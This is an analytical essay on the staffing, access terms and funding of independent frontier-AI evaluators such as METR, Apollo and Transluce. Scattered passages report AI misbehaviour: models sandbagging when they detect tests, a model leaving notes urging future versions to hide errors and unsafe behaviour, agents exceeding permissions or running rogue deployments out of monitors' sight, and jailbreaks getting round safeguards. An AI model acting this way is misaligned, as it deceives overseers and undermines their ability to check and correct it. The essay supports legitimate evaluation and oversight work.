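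Evaluators may still have good reasons to keep their staff in separate teams. A team that stays with one lab gets to know its systems, its engineers and its earlier models, so its next test should go faster. If that familiarity cuts the average test from 21 days to 14, the three pairs have a mean wait of about 6 days, which is shorter than the shared pool's. I know of no published figures on how much time familiarity saves, and a third may be optimistic. An embedded team can also examine things that an outside team can't reach through an API.

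An evaluator could also, for example, commit two of its six teams to long assignments and keep the other four in a pool for launches at any lab that will accept them. Only the pool would be available at short notice, so a lab asking how quickly METR can respond would need to know the size of its pool, not just its total headcount.

### What a lab and an evaluator could promise each other

A lab could promise to give the evaluator six weeks' notice of the fortnight in which it expects to release a model, and to report any change of date within a day. In return, the evaluator could promise to say within a few days whether it will have a team available.

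Advance notice does not by itself add capacity. If every lab gives six weeks' notice, the same number of teams still has to meet the same requests on the same days. But notice gives the evaluator time to reschedule a research project or a review, and it gives both sides time to agree on terms and connect the software before the model is ready. If no team will be free, the lab learns this in time to find another evaluator or move the launch.

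A lab can also promise to delay release until the evaluator has finished. With six shared teams the average delay would be 10.5 days, which is a lot to ask of a company racing four others. A staged release would make the delay easier to accept. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave Sol to a group of "trusted partners" on 26 June, the day METR published its findings. A lab could start with such a group and delay only the general release, earning some money and learning something about the model in the meantime. The drawback is that people outside the company would already be using the model during the test, and evaluators who worry about what a model does inside the lab would say that testing it just before general release is still late.

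A reserved slot is a stronger promise, because the evaluator keeps a particular team free in particular weeks, whether or not the model is ready. This gives the lab certainty, but the evaluator has to allow for delays. If a launch may slip by up to two weeks, a team has to be held for five weeks to cover a three-week test. Seven such reservations a month would take 7 × 35/30, or about 8.2 teams, compared with 4.9 for the testing itself. Without reservations, eight shared teams could serve the same labs with a mean wait of a day. Someone also has to pay for the weeks when a reserved team has no model to test. Reserved slots therefore make most sense for the few launches where a missed test would matter most, for example when a lab expects a large jump in ability.

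Alternatively, the evaluator can promise shorter tests that it can reliably deliver. Shorter tests reduce waits because they both lower the load and free each team sooner. If the average request takes 14 days instead of 21, the mean wait with six teams is under a day. Cutting the tests by a third therefore reduces waits slightly more than hiring two extra teams would.

At the extreme, the evaluator could guarantee every lab a minimum test. If that test took one team a week, four teams could offer it for all seven launches. One request in ten would have to wait, and the mean wait would be about 7 hours. The other two of the six teams could do longer work on the models that seem to need it. METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 was already a step in this direction, since METR called it preliminary and used only five tasks.

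A week-long minimum test might show that a model is far better than its predecessor at something dangerous, which would help the evaluator decide where to send the two remaining teams. It would rarely support a claim that a model can't do something, since that takes long elicitation. The public could also hear only that an outside evaluator tested the model. METR (2026) tried to prevent this misunderstanding in its post on Sol by telling readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that they could rely on METR to provide. An evaluator that promises every lab a week's work should publish an equally plain statement with each result, including which questions it had no time to examine.

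## Why evaluators cannot hire fast enough

The evaluator in the queueing example needed 24 to 32 people free to take on launches. In the summer of 2026, METR had about 35 employees in total, including operations and policy staff. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to find enough talented researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts the interview and puts the top salary in METR's job advertisements at $503,000. According to a longer account, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about models' internal reasoning. He said he would be very happy to see ten times as much talent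 in the field.

People who run charities seldom say that money is not their problem, so this claim deserves more weight than Barnes's complaint in May that METR was under-resourced. But a shortage of people always depends on the salary offered, and METR might well find more researchers if it paid them a million dollars a year.

METR has grown quickly. By its own count, its technical team more than doubled in 19 months, from about 12 people in April 2025 to 27 in November 2026. In November its website also named six operations staff, not counting leadership and policy. The New York Times called METR a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, in an article that also ran in The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. In October CNBC (2026) reported fewer than 50 full-time staff, based on METR's website.

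METR still lacks the capacity for the work it wants to do. In a summer 2026 job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR admitted that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require.

### What an evaluation team has to know

Evaluators can find some of the skills they need in the ordinary job market. Running AI agents at scale is mostly cloud engineering. METR (2026) asked for at least eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure for one post of this kind, because its systems have to keep many thousands of containers (isolated software environments) running at once. Familiarity with AI safety was only a bonus. Thousands of technology companies train such engineers, and a good one should be useful within weeks.

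Going without needed staff is expensive. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on METR's hiring, points out that the thief who stole METR's access key used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. That amount would have paid a senior engineer for a year.

Elicitation is harder to teach. Newcomers can practise with prompts and tools on public models, but they will find it much harder to know what further training would have changed. In 2024 METR listed as an open research question whether anyone could predict which failures a little fine-tuning would fix and which reflect a deeper limit. Lab staff who train models can guess better because they can compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

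Judging results in biology or cybersecurity takes years of experience, which people mostly gain in laboratories and security firms unconnected to frontier AI, so it is hard to find someone who also understands models. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on two employees and a contractor, according to CNBC. Five days after publishing its report, METR advertised the post *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. It wants someone who has investigated severe security incidents from start to finish and also knows how labs train and deploy frontier models. The salary is $402,048 to $578,583, and the bottom of that range is about 40% higher than for the evaluation post. METR plans to send this person into a lab with one to four colleagues, so it could perhaps put a forensic specialist and an AI researcher on the same team instead of looking for both skills in one person.

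Interpreting training evidence probably depends most on experience inside labs. When METR studied research at Anthropic, it had to work out why progress had sped up. According to the transcript of the 80,000 Hours podcast *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out extra computing power and concluded that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Such judgments require a sense of how much a lab's progress normally varies, which few people outside the labs have had the chance to observe.

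Test results can also be hard to interpret without knowledge of how models are trained. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that models with hidden chains of thought are harder to evaluate well, because a model that can reason at length might work out that it is being tested and play down its abilities. Even when evaluators can read the reasoning, they need to know whether training has taught the model to make its reasoning look harmless. METR's risk report of May 2026 relied partly on statements from the labs that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Someone who has built a training system for these models is more likely to know how it could have that effect by accident.

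The last skill is turning mixed evidence into a risk judgement that withstands criticism. In the May report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without people's knowledge or permission), but could not hide a large one from an active company investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the basis for this judgement: test results, information on how companies use and monitor their agents, past incidents, and cases where evidence was notably absent. METR put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

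Working at a lab helps with this, but I doubt it is enough, because few people have written such a report about several competing companies. A newcomer can learn by drafting sections for an experienced author to critique, but the May project took METR about three months, and at that pace a newcomer would see only four projects a year. METR also cannot leave the design of its tests to AI yet, since its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

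### Pay, shares and vetting

METR has raised its salaries to compete. In May 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. A roughly similar evaluation job in 2026 paid $286,000 to $503,000, so the bottom of the range rose by more than half and the top by a fifth. In June 2026 METR also advertised the possibility of "much higher" pay for exceptional and very experienced researchers in its listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*.

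METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top labs, but labs also give their staff shares. Chris Painter, METR's president, acknowledged in the Business Insider interview that people who moved from a lab would get similar pay but no shares. An engineer who received $450,000 in salary and another $450,000 in shares each year at a lab would lose half their income by moving to METR at the same salary. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing may make this sacrifice harder, because employees can see what their shares are worth, but those who have already sold a few million dollars' worth can more easily afford to leave.

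Conflict-of-interest rules make it harder still to use former lab staff. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. A researcher who leaves Anthropic and keeps the shares could therefore assess OpenAI but not Anthropic, the lab whose systems they know best. The rule is sensible, since an evaluator with a large holding could lose a lot of money by publishing a damaging report. But it means that some people who give up future shares by leaving a lab also lose money if they have to sell their existing shares at a bad time.

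Borrowing staff from a lab for a few months would quickly give evaluators the experience they need, but staff who expect to return to the lab would have a reason not to embarrass it. Staff seconded from universities or security firms would have less of this conflict of interest, but they are less likely to have worked on frontier training.

Then the evaluator has to choose among the applicants. METR's *Careers* describes a process that can include a coding test, take-home work, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. An older general notice described trials of one to four weeks, which would have been hard to fit around a full-time job at a lab. Careful selection is especially important because new employees may soon handle unreleased models and confidential documents. But experienced staff, who have the least time to spare, have to mark the tests and run the trials. METR has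 an advantage because, as a nonprofit research organisation, it can usually sponsor H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, outside the annual lottery that most for-profit evaluators in the US would have to enter.

Painter thinks that more lab employees would join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. There may be many such employees. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed a public letter warning that AI development might be outrunning human control. If 2% of them moved to METR, its technical staff would nearly double. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, so even 2% may be too many to expect, but the example suggests that METR lacks people willing to join on its terms at least as much as it lacks people who could do the work.

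### Why output falls before it rises

Suppose a team of eight experienced evaluators decides to hire four newcomers. If we count one experienced person's evaluation work as one unit, the team's output starts at 8. The remaining numbers are also invented:

- Recruiting the four newcomers takes all of one experienced person's time for three months.
- Each newcomer then takes up 40% of an experienced person's time for three months, 20% for the next three and 10% for the three after that.
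- A newcomer does 10% of an experienced person's work in the first three months, then 40%, then 70%, and after nine months does as much as anyone else.

| Period | Experienced time spent on recruiting or training | Work done by newcomers | Team's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recruiting | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Three months of recruiting | 1.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Months 1–3 after arrival | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
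| Months 4–6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Months 7–9 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Months 10–12 | 0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

Output stays below its starting level for six months. The team doesn't make up the lost work until nearly eight months after the newcomers arrive, or almost eleven months after it began recruiting. Eventually it can do 50% more work than before, so hiring is worthwhile for an evaluator that can get through the first six months.

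The low point is 15% below where the team started. For the evaluator with six launch teams in the queueing example, a 15% loss would leave the equivalent of 5.1 teams, barely more than the 4.9 needed to keep up with requests. A backlog would build up over those months and take a long time to clear. An evaluator should therefore try to hire before it is busy, though it can't easily tell when that will be.

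The problem is worse in the scarcest skills than the team's total shows. If only two of the eight can read training evidence, and they have to teach all four newcomers, teaching takes up the equivalent of 1.6 people's time for the first three months. That leaves 0.4 of a person to do the work itself, a fall of 80%. Hiring more newcomers at once would not help, because the two experts would have almost no time left to teach them.

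Departures make the shortage worse. When a newcomer leaves for a lab after six months, the team has lost about four and a half weeks of experienced work, even after counting the newcomer's own contribution. Losing one of the two people who can read training evidence would do much more damage.

Real training times will vary with the job. An experienced cloud engineer might repay the time spent training them within a few weeks, while someone learning to write risk judgements could easily need more than a year. METR also expects new specialists to help with the next round of hiring. Its forensic investigators, for example, are supposed to spend part of their time between investigations recruiting and building tools.

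### Growth at METR and at benchmark companies

Between March and June 2026, METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. It also moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. Because the contractors were already working on METR's systems, capacity grew somewhat less than headcount. The chief operating officer may add more than one person's worth of capacity if researchers can spend less time on management.

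Vals AI has grown faster, from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, according to CNBC. That increase is equal to most of METR's staff, but Vals AI builds benchmarks that measure how well models do tasks from particular industries, so headcount alone may overstate how much the field has gained.

The gain for risk assessment is much smaller. METR's May report used four of its own benchmarks and two others, so good tests from elsewhere can save a risk assessor some work. Companies like Vals AI also teach engineers to run models reliably and check results, and some of those engineers may later move to an evaluator that studies dangerous behaviour. But a score on tasks such as accounting is weak evidence of whether an agent could evade a lab's monitoring. Benchmark companies also compete with these evaluators for engineers, and a for-profit company can offer them shares.

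Firm headcounts for Apollo Research, Transluce and Redwood Research are harder to find. Apollo wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that it had been taking steps toward working inside labs. Its six-person project at OpenAI followed, which must be a substantial commitment for a small organisation.

Embedding evaluators in labs could relieve the shortage of people who can read training evidence. Reuters reported that the six METR employees at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. After some months, they should know much more about how a frontier lab works, without having held its shares or depended on it for a salary. They could then teach colleagues the general skills without passing on Anthropic's secrets, but their experience will also make them people a lab would like to hire.

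## What labs allow evaluators to see, and the cost of working with rivals

Hiring more experts does not help an evaluator that lacks access to what it has to judge, as UK AISI found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness in the model's safeguards, and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified, serious cybersecurity jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly run the tests that would have checked this, and complains that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. UK AISI does not lack technical skill, so a few more experts would probably have made no difference.

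In 2024 METR argued that labs' reluctance to share access limited evaluators more than their own staff shortage did. That claim is easier to test now because two labs have given evaluators access on very different terms.

### What each level of access can show

An evaluator using the public interface has the same access as any customer. This was the first option listed when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, asked labs for the highest level of technical access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. A successful attack through this interface is good evidence that the model can be misused, because if testers can get help with breaking into a server, so can criminals. A refusal proves much less, because filters may be hiding an ability the model has.

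A version without safeguards, like the one OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol, removes that doubt. But it is useless for judging the safeguards, because evaluators need the exact configuration the public will get. One lab told the Future of Life Institute that UK AISI had received an early version of the lab's safeguards. A lab can keep adjusting its filters until launch, so a result from an early version may be out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

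A model's raw reasoning can reveal why it did something. Suppose an agent finds a password during a test and doesn't use it. If the agent wrote in its reasoning beforehand that this was probably a test, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use, but an evaluator who sees only the actions would count the run as a pass. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

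Training checkpoints are copies of a model that a lab saves at different stages of training. By comparing several, an evaluator can find out when a behaviour appeared and what kind of training preceded it. Another joint project between Apollo Research and OpenAI looked at reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for. An evaluator can't see that trend in the finished model alone. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also published a finding that Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who used the final version for a few days might never have discovered this.

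Evaluators need access to internal documents and staff to answer questions that aren't about the model. Apollo Research gives as examples whether a company's monitors cover everywhere it runs its models, and how the company responds when they flag something. Documents alone are useful but not sufficient. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it could criticize the staff survey, partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, but it could not conclude from the survey's flaws that the risk was high. METR has also conceded that its review practices would not work against a developer that tried to game them. Evaluators who can read the underlying records and talk to the people who made them can check the facts as well as the reasoning.

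"Independently evaluated" can describe any of these levels, which is a reason to grade them. AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's founding framework, which has 47 co-authors. The framework defines four "AI Assurance Levels" and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

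Extra labour can make up only slightly for missing access. An evaluator who can't fine-tune a model can spend more weeks on prompts and tools, and may draw out some of the ability that fine-tuning would reveal. But a hundred people with only the public interface could not find out whether a lab's monitors cover its internal agents. METR's 2024 claim seems clearly right for questions of that kind.

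### Anthropic's terms

Both embedded programmes date back to September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into the labs. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

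UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds two terms that may matter more than the laptops. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR may also describe what kind of information was removed in each case and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, so readers can tell whether they are missing a customer's name or a piece of evidence.

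Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluator, and only METR, in the top tier, has these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. People who compare Anthropic's programme with OpenAI's usually have the top tier in mind, which makes Anthropic's programme look somewhat better than it is.

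### OpenAI's four agreements

On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had named four areas of work for assessors and seven principles, including time to fix findings before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also contains protocols on matters such as scope, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, and publication.

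The table compares the terms, using the evaluators' announcements and press reports of what OpenAI and Anthropic announced. The sources for OpenAI's announcement include ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the passages Zvi quotes from the company's post.

| Evaluator and lab | Subject | Length | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | No end date reported | Tools and systems comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; Anthropic may remove narrow categories of information |
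| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them | Four months | Relevant code and data, training results with reasoning, checkpoints, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two public reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | None reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rule: publication after it redacts confidential information |
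| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs through the model's internal workings | None reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

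OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Apollo's assignment fits this definition. It will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people can complete a list this short. But UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, so Apollo could not use it to pursue a troubling finding unrelated to the four claims.

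METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. Within the one training run, it can set its own priorities and keep revising its searches and experiments. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, for which an evaluator would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than that.

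Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but it can withhold data for reasons of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. The limits on data access and the rule about conversations make each other stricter. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI does not attest to it, Apollo can publish the claim only if it finds the gap in the logs, and it may not have access to the logs for that week.

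Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each person on the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what it got. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report.

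Of the agreement's terms, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models harms the public most. A large part of the argument for embedding evaluators is that a model can do damage inside a company before its release. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model and the committee will read about it, but outsiders will hear only about models they can already use.

Goodfire's work is closest to ordinary technical help. Zvi thought it looked like contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as outside scrutiny.

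### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed read the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, he argued that embedded auditing cannot serve its purpose if auditors see less than employees do and are limited to one set task. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why they had to, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access, nobody had a good answer.

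Zvi reports that all three researchers believe the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. He also writes that OpenAI dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, and he worries that this will make the remaining staff more guarded with evaluators. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account of the dismissals.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She objected to these limits because, she argues, employees tell evaluators what they have overlooked. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's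 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the terms it describes match those in the evaluators' announcements.

OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it designed its protocols, with input from the assessors, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and it has a process for giving assessors statements about what they learn informally. It also expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce plans a follow-up in early 2027 with broader access.

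The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its September pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It is harder to say whether the terms are unreasonable. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and letting four organisations inside a company creates a greater risk of leaks than letting in one. But security doesn't explain why an approved assessor, working on a company device in a company office, should need OpenAI's involvement before talking to a willing engineer. Anthropic, which has similar secrets, encourages such conversations.

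*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research centre GovAI, offers a standard that neither company wrote. It recommends continuous work, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. It also names three areas that developers should open at once: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions of those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's agreements cover alignment well and monitoring in part. The announced subjects do not include the permissions of internal agents, although agents exceeding their permissions prompted the demand for outside evaluators. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months also fall short of continuous work.

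### More material than a small team can read

Anthropic's more generous terms may give evaluators more material than they can handle. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people with that access would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He added that he would still rather have the six people than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been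 asking for.

Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers on the Hugging Face investigation had two days on site at OpenAI, then came back twice, for six days in all. Working eight hours a day each, they would have had 144 hours between them, enough to read about 1,700 transcripts at five minutes each if they did nothing else. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details.

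A team that can't read everything has to sample. If it reads a share *s* of the documents at random, and a problem has left traces in *k* of them, then

chance of finding at least one trace = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If the team reviews a tenth of the material, it has an 88% chance of finding a problem that left traces in 20 documents, but only a 10% chance of finding one that appears in a single memo. A small team with full access is therefore quite good at finding widespread problems but poor at finding isolated lapses, such as a monitor that somebody forgot to switch back on, which may do as much harm.

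A tip from an employee greatly improves these odds, because the team then knows which memo to open. The terms on which evaluators can talk to staff therefore partly determine the team's capacity. A lab that restricts these conversations makes the same six people less productive, and understaffing alone doesn't explain the result.

### What it costs to work for rivals

An evaluator that works for several labs has to keep each lab's secrets from the others, and from most of its own staff. METR's policy, which it described in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what a non-public model can do, when METR will evaluate it, or which developer it comes from. Each such model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in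 a conversation know the real name.

Maintaining information silos takes METR's staff time as well as discretion. Only people on an evaluation can generate or read the model's output, and for each evaluation METR makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis code that only they can open. If four people are testing playful-panda and can't explain a strange transcript, they may not be allowed to show it to the colleague who would recognise the fault at once. If they fix a bug in their copy of the code, somebody has to make the same fix in the other copies without revealing where it came from. METR also trains new staff one-to-one, with a colleague playing someone who asks awkward questions, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

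The rules also restrict what METR's staff can say in public. They may comment on labs only using public information, and only on specific points. For example, they can say that a lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communication they should not say that no lab is close to a particular capability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model counts as a possible slip, because it reveals something by exclusion. These precautions are sensible, but they limit how much the people who know most about several labs can say publicly about how those labs compare.

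METR's published rules don't forbid staff to move from one lab's project to another's, but moving them is hard in practice. Each person added to a project is one more who knows the lab's secrets, and a lab that approves assessors individually, as OpenAI does with Transluce, may need to screen a substitute first. OpenAI's protocols also include a heading on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR is the only evaluator in both companies' programmes, so these constraints affect it most. If its team at OpenAI also had six people, the two labs together would take 12 of its 27 technical staff, and neither team could easily help the other in a busy week.

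Contracts also differ in what they let evaluators publish. METR does not need Anthropic's approval to publish, while OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about Sol. An evaluator that wants to publish one finding about both companies has to satisfy the stricter terms of each. METR faced this problem in the 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that led to its Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote five reports, a private one for each company and a public one, and the companies could approve what non-public evidence appeared in the public one.

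METR says it also let companies withdraw from this pilot without public notice and tried to avoid inviting comparisons between participants. The option to withdraw probably made it easier for cautious companies to join. But a company with a damaging private report has the most reason to leave, so the published results may look better than the full set would have. Readers also can't tell whether any other company started and dropped out.

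Evaluators have a good reason to avoid comparing labs. The companies did not all share the same evidence, and a ranking would penalise labs for being candid, because a lab that discloses more of its embarrassing incidents will look worse than one that discloses few. But customers and legislators want to know which lab is the most careless, and an evaluator that can't tell them gives that lab little reason to improve.

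Labs join these programmes voluntarily and can offer less next time, which could make an evaluator timid. The record so far is fairly encouraging. In May, METR published its judgement that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other outsider. OpenAI's case is more mixed. It invited METR back after the Hugging Face investigation, but on narrower terms than METR had proposed. These are only two cases, and outsiders cannot see the criticisms that an evaluator decided to leave out.

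### When access is the limit, and when staff are

When a lab gives evaluators only a finished model for a few days, access is the limit on what they can learn about training, monitoring or internal use. Access was also the limit when UK AISI tried to verify GPT-5.5's safeguards, a narrow technical check for which it had the staff but not the right test conditions.

At OpenAI, access still seems to limit Apollo more than staff time does. Apollo has roughly 104 person-weeks, or 26 for each of the four claims, which is generous for this field. It is less clear which of the two limits METR more there. OpenAI turned down the broad survey, but METR may not have had enough staff for one while six of its people were at Anthropic.

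METR's work at Anthropic is now limited by its staff. It can ask to see almost anything that the company's own risk teams see, and most of what it misses will be material it doesn't have time to read. METR's 2024 claim no longer holds there, because Anthropic did what METR had asked labs to do.

Google, Meta and xAI, which signed the same White House document as Anthropic and OpenAI, could follow quickly. If all three offered METR Anthropic's terms and it placed six people at each of the five labs, it would need 30 technical staff for embedded work alone, three more than it has. An evaluator needs most of a year to recruit and train people, but a lab can grant access with one decision, so METR would have to hire for this access before any lab had promised it.

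Better evidence should arrive early in 2027. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, and its report will list the access requests OpenAI declined and explain how this affected the conclusions. Apollo has promised to name the questions it couldn't assess. If both also say which questions they dropped for lack of time, outsiders will be able to directly compare the effects of limited access and limited time.

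## Who pays for independent evaluation

An evaluator has to pay its staff even in weeks when no lab has a model to test. Its funding source affects which tests it can afford to run and how much it stands to lose by publishing unfavorable results.

### Donations

METR gets almost all its funding from donations. CNBC reports that its contributions came to $13.6 million in 2024, and in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Donors can pay out a commitment over several years, so the $71 million doesn't show how much METR can spend in a year. For example, in October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of this was for METR, more than all the contributions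 it recorded that year.

METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It declines donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. This rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since some of those employees are rich and worried about AI.

Donations can pay for work that no lab would commission. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in 2025 it tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement. Donations can also pay for staff who are between evaluations, if the donor attaches no conditions. According to METR's *Why donate?*, donations made through its usual platform are unrestricted, so METR could spend them on a team that is waiting for a model launch. A grant for a named project is harder to use that way, and donors may question the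 value of funding idle teams.

Donor funding also creates a bias. Many people who give to METR presumably do so because they worry about dangerous AI, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise money. METR has published some reassuring findings, including that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It argues that having a wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent. This makes it less vulnerable to losing any one donor, but offers less protection against findings that would put off most of them because they share the same worry.

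### Free computing from labs

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free tokens from them for its evaluations, research and engineering. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR said the free tokens and its work with non-public models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR hasn't published what the tokens are worth. A thief who stole its access key used credits at a rate of about $10 million a year, and METR didn't notice at once. This suggests that METR's own use wasn't tiny, though it may have been watching its accounts poorly.

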